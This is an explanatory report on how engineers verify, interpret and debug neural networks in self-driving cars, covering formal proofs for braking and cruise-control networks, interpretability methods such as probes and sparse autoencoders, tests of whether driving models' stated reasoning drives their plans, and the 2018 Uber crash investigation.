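The main test used an emergency-braking controller with 81 neurons, which sets the brake force based on the car's speed and its distance to a stationary vehicle. A second network with 80 neurons converts the brake force into acceleration. Tran and colleagues trained the controller in the CARLA simulator on approaches at 90 to 100 km/h, starting about 100 m from the obstacle. For the starting states in step 1 above, two older methods gave useless results after two time steps (0.13 s), while the star sets stayed tight for 50 steps. The exact method took 831 seconds and the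 faster one took 104 seconds.

At every step, the car had to have enough time left to stop by braking fully. Tran and colleagues raised the starting speed until they could no longer prove this. The last column of the table comes from applying their formula for the stopping distance under full braking, v²/25, to the shortest distance in each range.

| Starting distance | Highest speed proved safe | Highest speed from which full braking could stop the car |
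|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 4 m/s | 16 m/s |
| 30–40 m | 8 m/s | 27 m/s |
| 50–60 m | 15 m/s | 35 m/s |
| 70–80 m | 21 m/s | 42 m/s |
| 90–100 m | 26 m/s | 47 m/s |

The proved speeds are well below the physical limits. This may be partly because the network was trained only on fast, distant approaches, and because the training penalised stopping too far from the obstacle. The method may also have failed to prove safety for some starting states that are in fact safe.

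A more serious limitation is that these proofs cover only 50 steps, or 3.3 s. In one simulated run, the car started 97.3 m from the obstacle at 25.55 m/s and took 8.5 s to stop, 1.9 m short of it. When the proof ends, the car is still moving and full braking would still prevent a crash, but nobody has proved that the network will brake fully.

In the same study, Tran and colleagues examined four cruise-control networks with 60 to 200 neurons. Each network had to keep a safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead slowed suddenly. The researchers divided the starting positions into ten ranges and proved the 100-neuron network safe in all ten, but the 200-neuron network in only five. For the other five, the result was "uncertain", and random simulations found no violation. The larger network may be safe in those ranges too, since a failed proof is not evidence of a fault, but engineers who need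 a proof have good reason to prefer the smaller one.

### Verified controllers that crashed

Both of those systems receive exact distances and speeds. *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) studies a harder problem, in which a network steers a small racing car, the F1/10, directly from lidar measurements. The car drives along a hallway at up to 2.4 m/s and turns right at a corner. It starts anywhere within a 20 cm range and must stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 s.

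The lidar sends out 1,081 rays. For each one, the researchers wrote a formula for the distance to the wall, given the car's position and direction. Near a corner, a small uncertainty in the position means that a ray could hit either of two walls, and the verification tool, Verisig, has to follow both possibilities. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of rays. Verisig verified ten of the twelve controllers that used 21 rays and did not finish the other two. With 41 rays, it verified one network of two 64-neuron layers for 98 of the 100 parts of the starting range, and with 61 rays it did not complete any proofs. Analysing the network never took more than a fifth of the computing time. The rest was spent analysing the car and the lidar, so faster methods for networks alone would not help much.

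Ivanov and colleagues then drove a real car in a hallway of the same dimensions, with ten runs for each of the twelve controllers. Lidar rays can bounce off shiny surfaces and fail to return, which makes the wall look like open space. The researchers therefore did one set of runs with most of these surfaces covered and another with the hallway unchanged.

| Controllers using 21 rays | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, hallway unchanged |
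|---|---|---|
| 10 verified | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| 2 not verified | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The verified controllers would never have crashed if the model had been right, but one of them crashed in all ten runs in the unchanged hallway. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes to lidar faults, some of which occurred even with the surfaces covered. Removing five lidar rays near the corner in simulation produced similar crashes. They could not train a network that coped with such faults.

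They also conclude that, with the surfaces covered, verification was strongly correlated with safe driving. The counts don't support this, because the two unverified controllers crashed only once in 20 runs, but two controllers are too few to show the opposite. How hard a controller was to verify may be more informative. For three of the ten, Verisig had to divide the starting range into finer parts because small changes in the input had large effects. In the unchanged hallway, these three avoided a crash in 12 of 30 runs, and the other seven did so in 52 of 70. But six of those seven were trained with a newer algorithm, which could also explain the difference.

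### Proofs without a time limit

A cruise control has to be safe however long the trip is, so a proof that covers only a few seconds is not enough. VerSAILLE, a method Teuber and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives proofs that cover unlimited time. In a simple example, a robot drives towards a wall p metres away, and its controller sets a new speed v every T seconds.

1. Engineers write a rule for acceptable speeds: v ≥ 0 and Tv ≤ p.
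2. They prove that the rule is safe. If p is not negative now, then T seconds later the distance is p − Tv, which is not negative either. The same argument applies to the next period, and to every period after it.
3. They prove that the network obeys the rule, meaning that for every p ≥ 0 its output lies between 0 and p/T.

The last step only requires a bound on the network's output, so existing tools can check it without modelling the robot's motion over time. The rule's safety proof also applies to the network, because the network's output always stays within what the rule allows. The rule allows a range of speeds, so the network can still optimise comfort or energy use.

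For a real vehicle, engineers do the second step in differential dynamic logic, the formal language of KeYmaera X, which also checked the ACAS X theorem. The rules usually contain squared speeds, but most verification tools accept only linear limits, so Teuber and colleagues approximate the curves with straight segments. They then check exactly whether each counterexample is real or caused by the approximation.

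Verifying a cruise-control network or finding all its counterexamples took between 47 and 300 seconds. The proof holds for any length of driving time, but the rule assumes that the car ahead keeps a constant speed. The proof therefore does not cover the case where the car ahead brakes, which is when cruise control is most likely to cause a crash.

They also examined eight networks for vertical collision avoidance in aircraft, using the rule that Jeannin and colleagues had proved for ACAS X. If the intruder flies level, two of the networks are safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six are unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 separate regions of counterexamples. In one case, a network advises the pilot to climb and then to descend, and a near collision follows six seconds later. The two networks that are safe against a level intruder have counterexamples when the intruder is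 climbing or descending.

Another experiment concerned a network that steers an airship in wind. The network performed very well on average but was unsafe in large parts of its input range, because it failed in certain unlikely winds. Teuber and colleagues discovered this only through verification. Ordinary tests would have revealed it only if they happened to include those winds.

Engineers can also train a second network as a safety certificate. It marks a set of safe states that the controlled vehicle is meant never to leave once inside. If a tool proves this for every state in the set, a vehicle that starts there stays safe indefinitely. The 2026 competition included nine control tasks of this type, each with two to six state variables.

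### Rounding errors

All these proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds every result. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025), the source of the robot example, shows that rounding can invalidate a proof. When the robot reaches the wall, its rule permits only a speed of exactly zero. If rounding turns zero into a tiny positive number, the robot hits the wall. Slowing down earlier doesn't help, because the robot can never move back and small errors can add up until it touches the wall.

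The solution is to change the rule so that the robot may reverse, and to require T(v + δ) ≤ p, where δ is the largest possible error in the speed. With T = 1 s, a controller that sets

v = 9.5 − 100/(p + 10)

satisfies this rule. At the wall it reverses at 0.5 m/s, and it remains safe with errors of up to 0.25 in both the measured distance and the speed, for distances up to 100 m.

The cruise-control rule from 2024 had the same weakness. It let the car come so close that only perfectly executed maximum braking would prevent a crash. The original proof was correct, but it assumed exact real-number arithmetic, which no physical computer can fully provide. The three researchers revised the rule, proved the new version, and verified the network again with an allowance of 1.0 for errors in the commanded acceleration. The check took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for exact arithmetic. Another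 program then took about an hour and a half to generate code whose rounding errors stay within that allowance.

### No formula for a pedestrian

A requirement for a camera network would have to cover every image that contains a pedestrian, and nobody can define that set of images by conditions on pixel values. Salay and Czarnecki's conclusion that such categories need examples applies to proofs as much as to tests.

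The usual substitute is to start from a photograph with a known label and prove that small changes to its pixels don't change the network's answer. This protects against some kinds of noise and deliberate manipulation. But if a pedestrian takes one step to the side, many pixels change by far more than such a proof allows. One network in the competition's traffic-sign problems recognised 96% of signs in German test images, but 88% in Belgian and 82% in Chinese ones. Even if every proof about small changes to a few German photographs succeeded, those accuracies would stay the same.

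Some researchers look for the property in the network's internal activity rather than in the pixels. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Chih-Hong Cheng and colleagues studied an Audi network that turns a camera image into the next point for the car to drive to. They trained a small classifier on the activity in one of the network's last layers to recognise images with a given property, such as a sharp right-hand bend in the road. They verified only the layers after that point. A typical requirement is that whenever the classifier detects a sharp right-hand bend, the network never directs the car far to the left.

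This makes the proof small enough to complete, but the proof depends on two assumptions. The first is that the classifier recognises right-hand bends correctly. Engineers can only estimate its accuracy from test images, and a program in the vehicle cannot check its answers during driving. The second is that activity in the chosen layer stays within the range that the researchers recorded from training images, which a program in the vehicle can check during driving.

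Other researchers model the camera with a second network, a generator, which they train to draw realistic images from a few numbers. They connect its output to the network they want to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition problem that uses this approach for an aircraft taxiing on the ground. The generator receives the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. It draws the camera image that the controller uses to steer. The generator and controller together form one network with four inputs, for which engineers can write requirements in metres and degrees.

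In a second problem, a generator produces an image for a given distance, and another network estimates the distance from the image. The estimate must stay within a range slightly wider than that of the true distance. The images are only 32 or 64 pixels across.

A proof of this kind covers only the images the generator can produce. In the taxiing problem, two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 must represent all differences in light, weather and dirt on the lens. The lidar formula for the racing car relied on a similar assumption, and it failed on shiny walls. A generator's assumptions are also impossible to read, because it is itself a trained network. Modelling the camera still seems the more useful of the two approaches for closed-loop safety, because it connects the image to the vehicle's position. But engineers then need evidence that the generator's images include those the camera will produce,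 which is again a problem of coverage.

### Premises that still need tests

If every premise is true, a proved requirement holds for all the inputs it covers, including those that no tester would think of. Some premises concern the verification tools, which can contain bugs like any other software. The competition therefore includes artificial networks for which the organisers know the right answer, and others with counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find. A wrong answer loses a team 150 points, while a correct one earns 10. Because of rounding, a counterexample very close to the limit may count as valid on one computer but not on another, and the organisers say that their rules cannot completely eliminate this problem.

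Premises about the physical world are less certain. Tran and colleagues compared their model of the braking car with CARLA, which is itself a simulator. Their formula for full braking implies a deceleration of 12.5 m/s², more than ordinary tyres usually achieve even on a dry road. Under that formula, a car travelling at 26 m/s stops within 27 m once the brakes act, but at the 8 m/s² of the earlier example it needs 42 m.

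Measurements also show how often a sensor model's errors are small, but a proof requires a limit that the errors never exceed. Ivanov and colleagues found that more than 90% of the lidar rays that returned properly were within 5 cm of the model's prediction. A proof that allows for errors of up to 5 cm assumes that every ray is within that limit at every moment, but up to a tenth of these rays were not. Engineers can allow for larger errors, but the proof may then fail.

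When engineers retrain a network, they have to repeat the proof for the new weights. This is much less work than repeating a test programme, because the tools run automatically and often finish within hours. With VerSAILLE, the proof of the rule remains valid, so engineers only have to rerun the check that the network obeys it.

If the premises fail in one trip out of 10,000, the proof guarantees only that the controller will cause the type of crash in question in at most one trip out of 10,000. The proof is still valuable because premises are often easier to test than crash rates. A fleet can measure how quickly its vehicles slow at every hard stop, whereas gathering evidence about serious crashes takes many millions of miles of driving.

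## How can anyone tell what a driving network has learned?

A proof covers only inputs that somebody can describe, and nobody can describe every image that contains a pedestrian. Legibility has practical value because engineers who knew which rule a camera network follows could predict what it will do with images that no test or proof includes. But recorded driving never determines the rule completely.

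### Many rules fit the same recordings

In IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*, Philip Koopman imagines engineers who teach a car to avoid pedestrians by having people in orange safety shirts stand around it. The network may learn to recognise either arms and legs or orange shirts. Everyone in the recordings wears an orange shirt, and no orange shirt appears without a person in it, so both rules give the right answer on every training image and on every test image held back from the same sessions.

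An enormous number of rules can fit the same training data. Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts describe a scene, such as whether it contains a person, an orange object or rain. These facts have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. If the recordings include 1,000 of them, the data doesn't determine the right answer for the other 1,047,576, so 2 to the power of 1,047,576 different yes-or-no rules fit it perfectly. Training favours some of these rules over others, but not because they are safer. Researchers call a rule a "shortcut" if it works on the training data for the wrong reason.

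Dean Pomerleau developed ALVINN, one of the first driving networks, at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. He has described how his test vehicle suddenly swerved as it came to a bridge. After trying many different images on the network, he found that it had been using the grass at the roadside to judge the direction of the road, and the bridge had no grass.

A network that imitates human drivers can also mistake an effect for a cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera image that includes a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can fit the recordings by braking when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian. Covering the dashboard solves the problem, even though it gives the network less information.

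The car's recent motion can have the same effect as the dashboard light. In a minute of driving, recorded ten times a second, a driver might brake once for three seconds. Because the action changes only twice, the rule "repeat the previous action" is right 597 times out of 599 (99.7%), but a car that followed it would never start braking.

de Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V that fits this explanation. A network that received the car's recent path predicted held-back driving better than one that didn't, but it drove worse. It averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4, and needed 2.9 interventions, compared with 1.3. The collision figures have wide margins, but the direction agrees with their own tests on simpler tasks. In the video game Pong, for instance, showing the network its previous action improved its predictions and made it play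 worse.

One proposed method uses experiments to find the right causes of a driving decision. Engineers train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, so n inputs give 2ⁿ versions. They then either let different versions act and compare the results, or ask an expert what to do in situations where the versions disagree. The method needs a fairly short list of separate inputs, so engineers must first convert camera pixels into such a list.

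Driving networks can learn shortcuts that look like skill. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, found two in nearly all the best systems on the CARLA simulator. The systems recovered from drifting sideways largely by steering towards "target points", which mark the route ahead. They also slowed down by averaging possible plans. If a network assigns equal probability to standing still and to driving 10 m in the next second, the average is 5 m, so the car slows down although neither plan was to drive slowly. Jaeger and colleagues used these findings to design a system that scored 11 points more than the best earlier one on a CARLA benchmark.

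### Highlighting the pixels that matter

A saliency map colours each part of an image by its importance for the network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient,

importance of pixel i = |∂y/∂xᵢ|,

where y is the output, such as a steering angle, and xᵢ is the pixel's brightness. It can mislead even in simple cases. If the brake command is already at its maximum, a small change to any pixel leaves it there. The gradient is then zero everywhere, even if a pedestrian caused the braking.

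NVIDIA engineers designed a different method for PilotNet, their steering network. According to *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017), they wanted to improve the system and create trust that it was "paying attention to the essential cues for safe steering". The method averages the activity of the filters in each layer. It then enlarges the deepest layer's average to the size of the layer before it, multiplies it by that layer's average, and repeats the process until it reaches the input image. The resulting maps highlighted lane markings, road edges and other cars.

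These maps show where the image layers are active, but they do not use the final layers that calculate the steering angle. Replacing those final layers with a fixed command to drive straight on would produce the same map. The NVIDIA team therefore also tested how steering changed when they shifted only the highlighted parts of an image sideways, then only the background, then the whole image. Shifting the highlighted parts changed the steering almost as much as shifting everything, while shifting the background had much less effect. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports the conclusion that PilotNet's features resemble those that matter to a human driver.

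The shifting test gives good evidence of where the important pixels are, but not of which of their properties matter. In Koopman's example, the map could highlight a pedestrian's orange sleeves whether the network had learned to recognise arms or orange shirts.

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues published two "sanity checks" for saliency methods. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and separately trained a network on randomly shuffled labels. A saliency map that explains what a network has learned should change completely in both cases. Plain gradients passed, but some popular methods produced nearly the same maps, apparently because they mostly traced edges in the image. The networks tested were image classifiers, but the checks take little compute and would also work on driving networks.

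Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, list further reasons why heatmaps can be misleading. A feature may represent lighting or weather, which has no particular place in the image, or the car's own speed. In one driving network they studied, the way the image layers overlap made the centre of the picture light up regardless of what it contained.

### Changing one thing at a time

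Engineers can learn more by changing part of the input and keeping the rest fixed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) did this with a small planner that uses one front camera, the last four seconds of the car's motion, and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. They used an image-editing program to turn a green traffic light red, and the plan changed from driving on to stopping. Adding a stop sign made the planned path shorter.

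They also ran 9,000 images through the planner with every combination of three instructions and two motion histories, then calculated how much of the variation in its internal features came from each input. The image accounted for 14.3% alone and another 18.5% in combination with other inputs. The remaining two thirds came from the instruction and the car's past motion. These shares depend on how different the two chosen histories were. Motzkus and Bernhard found that removing the backward-facing camera from a planner called iPad had no effect on the planner's internal features, so the network had apparently learned not to use it.

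*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA model that receives images from four cameras and the car's recent motion, writes a sentence of reasoning, and plans the next 6.4 seconds of driving. The test used pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except that one had a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, 8 to 30 m ahead. The planned paths ran into the obstacle in 58.1% of samples at one group of sites and 65.0% at another.

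In 24 reconstructed street scenes, the model had 6 frontal collisions without an added obstacle and 19 after the researchers placed a stationary car 40 m ahead. The model could replan as it approached the car, and gentle braking, at no more than 1.4 m/s², would have stopped the vehicle in time.

Cercola and colleagues removed one input at a time from recorded drives to find out what the plan depended on instead. Removing the car's past motion changed the planned distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras. This is weak evidence of a shortcut, because any planner needs the car's speed. In 6.4 s, a car covers 64 m at 10 m/s but only 32 m at 5 m/s. They also found that planned distances in 273 recorded scenes followed the car's speed rather than its distance from a stationary object ahead. But most of those objects were cars parked at the kerb, which required no braking, so a good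 planner might have done the same. The matched pairs are much better evidence, because the obstacle was the only difference and the car had to respond to it. However, all these obstacles were artificial, and the researchers say real-world tests should follow.

Experiments of this kind answer only the questions that somebody asks. An engineer who never suspects the orange shirt won't think of removing it.

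### Reading the inner layers

A probe is a small classifier that engineers train on the activity h in one layer of a finished network. A common type calculates

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b))),

where p is the estimated probability that the scene has some property, such as an obstacle in the lane, and w and b are the probe's own settings. If the probe works on new scenes, that layer contains information about the property.

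Cercola and colleagues used a probe to check whether Alpamayo-1.5 had missed the obstacles, and found that it had not. Given one scene with an obstacle and one without, the probe would rank them correctly 99.8% of the time. Yet the model's plans ran into the obstacle in every scene at 8 to 12 m. Most plans at 8 m braked, but too late. Information about the obstacle was in the network but had too little influence on the plan, which the paper describes as a "perception–action binding gap". A safety engineer who relied on the probe alone would have wrongly concluded that the model could avoid the obstacles.

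The researchers then checked whether the planner could brake properly. As the model generated each plan, they nudged it towards a stop in front of the obstacle, without changing any weights. When they supplied the obstacle's exact position, the share of plans that ran into it fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, and all the remaining cases were at 8 m, where some obstacles left no room to stop. At the other sites, the share fell from 65.0% to 6.0%. When a small readout of the model's own layers supplied the position instead, the share was 11.7%. This suggests a simple repair, but the readout did not work in a second simulator. Retraining it there helped, though it still had trouble distinguishing a stopped car from a moving one.

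Probes find only properties that engineers choose in advance. Sparse autoencoders look for properties without such a list. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the autoencoder rewrites the layer's activity x as

x ≈ Dz,

where the columns of D are directions in the layer's activity and z contains the strength of each one. Training keeps most entries of z at zero, in the hope that each remaining entry, or "feature", stands for one recognisable thing. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most. That step has its own orange-shirt problem, because those images may have more than one thing in common.

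Gagvani and colleagues found four groups of features in their planner, for left turns, right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving. The groups identified the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy, but this was a relatively easy test because the instruction is one of the planner's inputs. In a harder test, the researchers directly strengthened features that responded to a red light, a stop sign or a pedestrian to see whether they also caused braking. The effect was in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing, and the correlation was 0.17. The features evidently contain some real information, but their names poorly predict what each one does.

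Motzkus and Bernhard applied the technique to GTRS, a planner that rates possible paths separately for collisions, progress, traffic lights and other criteria. Features that respond to a car ahead affected all the ratings, including the one for traffic lights. This may be because a close car ahead often means a queue at a junction. That correlation wouldn't help when the automated car is first at a red light. The benchmark can't show how much this matters, because the planner already scored 99.9% on traffic lights.

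They also switched off three features that seemed to lower several ratings. The overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593 and the rating for avoiding at-fault collisions from 0.918 to 0.972, while progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538. Inserting the autoencoder had already lowered the driving score from 0.524 to 0.496, even though it reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the layer. Other autoencoders of the same type gave scores between 0.418 and 0.552 with nothing switched off, so part of any such change may come from the autoencoder itself, though this gain looks too large to be explained that way alone. The researchers chose the three features for their effect on the ratings, without knowing what the features represented, so the experiment improved the planner but did not make it much more legible.

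### Intermediate results that people can read

Designers can instead train a network to produce readable intermediate results, such as a map of nearby road users, before it plans, as UniAD does. An engineer can then see at once if a cyclist is missing from the map, but not whether the planner uses the map. If the map is only a by-product, the planner may rely on other activity in the network and ignore a cyclist whom the map shows correctly.

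Designers can prevent this by giving the planner only the readable results. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) states the main objection, that interfaces designed by people can lose information that later stages need. For example, a box labelled "pedestrian" leaves out that the person is looking at a phone. If the planner receives a list of obstacles, engineers can delete one and see whether the plan changes, much as Shin proposes for messages between modules.

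### Reasons in words

The newest driving models also write down reasons for their decisions. NVIDIA's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a model that writes a short explanation before it generates a path, for example that it will slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. The company says these explanations make decisions easier to interpret and might allow safety checks during driving. It criticises earlier training data for citing vague causes such as "sunny weather" and for explaining decisions by events that had not happened yet. Its own data link each decision to evidence that was visible beforehand.

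NVIDIA reports that its model trained with reasons had up to 12% better planning accuracy in difficult cases than a version that only plans paths, and 25% fewer close encounters in simulation. A further stage of training, which rewarded the model for matching its words to its actions, raised NVIDIA's measure of consistency by 37%. These results, which are the developer's own, support the claim that training with reasons improves driving, but a sentence can match an action without causing it. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, warns that their reasoning can be coherent but have no causal link to the decision. LINGO-1, a commentary system that the British developer Wayve presented in 2023, is a clear example of words without control, because it described the driving but did not control the car.

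*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested the link between a model's stated reasoning and its planning by training models with and without different kinds of input. Leaving out the reasoning hardly affected planning, whereas leaving out the car's motion and navigation data made it much worse. The paper proposes that the reasoning is a by-product of training. However, comparing separately trained models can't show whether a particular model's plans depend on its stated reasoning.

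In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) changed the decision stated inside a trained model, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right", while keeping the images the same, and measured how far the planned path moved. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, because any new wording can shift the path slightly. For comparison, they blanked the cameras. The table gives average movements in metres. ORION's figures come from a different set of scenes.

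| Model | Reasoning deleted | Stated decision changed | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of some text mattered more than its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the meaning, but changing its stated decision moved the path only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras. Two other ways of changing the decision also had a strong effect on Alpamayo-1.5 but little effect on Alpamayo-R1. Alpamayo-1.5 had received the additional reward-based training, whereas the version of R1 in this study had not. The results are consistent with NVIDIA's claim that such training strengthens the link between the text and the path, though comparing two models provides only weak evidence.

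A model can respond weakly to a false sentence and still drive well. If the text says that the road is clear while the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should follow the cameras. But then the sentence doesn't control the car, and an engineer can't treat it as the reason for the action. A model that always acted on its own text would be easier to explain, but it could crash when the text was wrong.

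The researchers also compared the models' unedited words with their actions. AutoVLA went in the direction it stated in 66 of 74 cases. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, no better than chance. The test may undercount matches by the Alpamayo models, because they often describe small movements around an obstacle and the test records only which side the path ends on. On a bend with a radius of 500 m, the road itself shifts about 4 m sideways over 64 m. A car may also pass a parked lorry and return to its lane before the plan ends. Measuring the path relative to the lane would show whether this explains the result.

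In a third experiment, Manalu and colleagues edited the images to erase the object that a model had named in its reasoning. The new sentences no longer mentioned the object, so the words, at least, depend on the images. In some cases the stated manoeuvre changed but the path stayed almost the same. The paper shows examples but doesn't report how often this happened.

Cercola and colleagues found a similar gap for braking. When they turned a stopped vehicle 8 m ahead sideways, the share of Alpamayo-1.5's sentences that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 m. Most plans at 8 m already included hard braking, so the distance had little room to shrink. Stronger evidence comes from a separate test on 120 recorded drives, in which swapping the reasoning changed the planned distance less than altering any other input did.

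Questioning a driving model can't show whether its plans use what it knows. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tests ten driving models on what would follow from changes to a scene. A model that scores well can answer such questions, but it may still not use that knowledge when it plans.

### Must a safe controller be legible?

Koopman told IEEE Spectrum that looking inside a trained model reveals only statistical numbers, and that nobody knows exactly what it has learned. He wants companies to explain to an independent body how their algorithms work, how well their data represent different situations, and why their simulations are adequate. The case for legibility is that it can reveal problems that tests miss. Anyone who knew that ALVINN followed the grass could have predicted trouble on every bridge before a vehicle reached one.

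The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton took the opposite view in a 2018 interview with Wired. He said that requiring AI systems to explain themselves would be a disaster, because people can't explain most of what they do either, and that regulators should judge a self-driving car by whether it kills fewer people. Waymo's crash record is the best support for this position, since people can compare it with that of human drivers without understanding the networks.

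Explanations can also make people overconfident. A reviewer who reads "stop for the vehicle ahead" may approve a model whose planned path hardly depends on that sentence. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable by design instead of explaining black boxes after the fact. In cars, this is realistic for small controllers and lookup tables, but nobody has shown that it works for a whole camera network.

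Measured performance seems to be better evidence than explanations of the network when there is enough of it, meaning many miles with the same software in the same conditions. The argument for legibility is strongest where that record is missing, as with a new city, a new software version or a rare hazard, but today's explanations are also least reliable in those cases. For now, they are more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. Cercola and colleagues, for example, combined a probe with controlled changes and found a serious weakness that would rarely show up in ordinary recordings, because human drivers seldom approach a stationary obstacle at speed.

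An explanation can also help investigators after a crash, when they need to account for one event rather than predict all future ones.

### What would confirm the intended rule?

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes three demands on an explanation of a vision model. People must be able to understand it, controlled experiments must be able to test it, and it must allow precise changes to the model's behaviour. Suppose the intended rule is "stop before any stationary obstacle in the lane". Engineers could test it as follows:

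1. Before testing, write down the rule and its likely rivals, such as "keep the recent speed" and "brake when brake lights come on".
2. Build scenes in which the rules disagree, and keep them out of the training data. One example is an unlit obstacle in front of a car that has been driving steadily.
3. Check the size of the response as well as its direction. If the car has to stop, moving the obstacle 10 m further away should move the planned stopping point by 10 m, and repainting the obstacle should not move it at all.
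4. Find the internal features that represent the obstacle and suppress them. The car should then drive on as if the lane were empty, and its other behaviour should stay the same.
5. Repeat the tests in a closed loop and in unfamiliar places.

None of the networks in this section has passed all five steps. Alpamayo-1.5 fails the second step in simulation. The small planner that Gagvani and colleagues studied stopped for an edited red light, but its internal features predicted braking poorly, and nobody tested it in a closed loop.

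If a network stops correctly in 300 randomly chosen scenes where a rival rule would fail, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of such scenes. This rules out the rival as a general description of the network's behavior, but other rules that nobody has written down may fit all 300 results. For the two-input braking network, a computer can compare the output with the formula over the whole input range, so it no longer matters what the network "really" learned. For a camera network, engineers can confirm only that the intended rule has survived every test against the rivals people have thought of.

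Like any other test or proof, the result also applies to only one set of weights. Replacing the stated decision with one from another scene moved Alpamayo-R1's path by 0.07 m and Alpamayo-1.5's by 0.48 m, although both have the same architecture.

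## When the vehicle fails, can the cause be found and the repair confirmed?

When a vehicle fails on the road, engineers have to explain that one event and stop it from happening again. This is a narrower task than searching a network for hidden rules, because they don't have to guess which situations will expose the problem. The work has six steps.

1. Record what the sensors received, what the software calculated and what the car did.
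2. Replay the recording and check that the software makes the same mistake.
3. Locate the component where the error arose.
4. Name the cause, such as missing training data, a wrong label, a wrong requirement or a sensor's limits.
5. Repair it.
6. Show that the failure is gone and that nothing else has become worse.

### From two inputs to a camera

All six steps are easy for the small braking network, which brakes too late at high speed. The recording of a crash needs only gap and speed, and feeding in 60 m and 30 m/s reproduces the mistake. When the engineer reruns the crash with the formula's decision in place of the network's, the car stops, so the fault is in the decision and not in the brakes. The training data contain no speed above 20 m/s, which suggests the cause. After adding faster examples and retraining, the engineer can compare the network with the formula over the whole range.

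Engineers have no formula to substitute for a camera network, but in a modular pipeline they can replace the output of perception with the true positions of everything nearby. If this prevents the crash, they know that perception contributed to it. An end-to-end network may have no separate perception output to replace. Engineers can edit its input images or probe its inner layers, but neither method reliably identifies a faulty part.

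To find the cause, engineers have to go back to the training data. If the data contain no scenes like the one in which the vehicle failed, missing data are probably the cause. If they contain similar scenes with wrong labels, the labels are the likely cause. If they contain many similar scenes with correct labels, engineers have to look elsewhere, for example at the sensor or at a shortcut the network has learned.

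Engineers can test such a theory by retraining the network with new examples, but training runs vary, so a failure may disappear by chance. They therefore need a control, a network retrained without the new examples. If the control also passes, the new examples may not have caused the improvement.

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian who kept changing class

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot enforce safety rules, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

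The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. It then switched several times between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each switch also erased the record of her movement, as *Blind Spot* explains. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers almost 8 m in 5.6 seconds, but software that restarts with a "new" object at each switch has little movement from which to predict a path.

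The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. It then delayed braking for one second, a delay that Uber had added to stop the car from reacting to false alarms. The car was travelling at about 19 m/s and had 23 m left, but it needed about 26 m to stop, by the braking formula from the earlier example. Full braking without the delay would have reduced the impact speed from about 17 m/s to about 7.5 m/s.

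Keeping the record of the pedestrian's movement could have prevented the collision, and removing the delay would have made it much less severe. A better classifier might also have prevented it, but would have left both design faults in place. The NTSB also identified a wrong requirement. Its report, quoted in Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn't Designed to See Jaywalkers*, says: "The system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the safety operator's failure to watch the road, which shows how much the cause investigators name depends on whether they are explaining the crash or the software.

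NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* covers how the system worked and what Uber changed after the crash. Uber told investigators that it had run the revised software on the sensor data from the crash. The new version detected the pedestrian 88 m away and would have started braking about four seconds before the original impact. At 19 m/s, the car travels 76 m in four seconds, which is ample distance to stop. This is good evidence that the revision handles that recording, but it is only one recording, and Uber's engineers knew it well when they wrote the revision.

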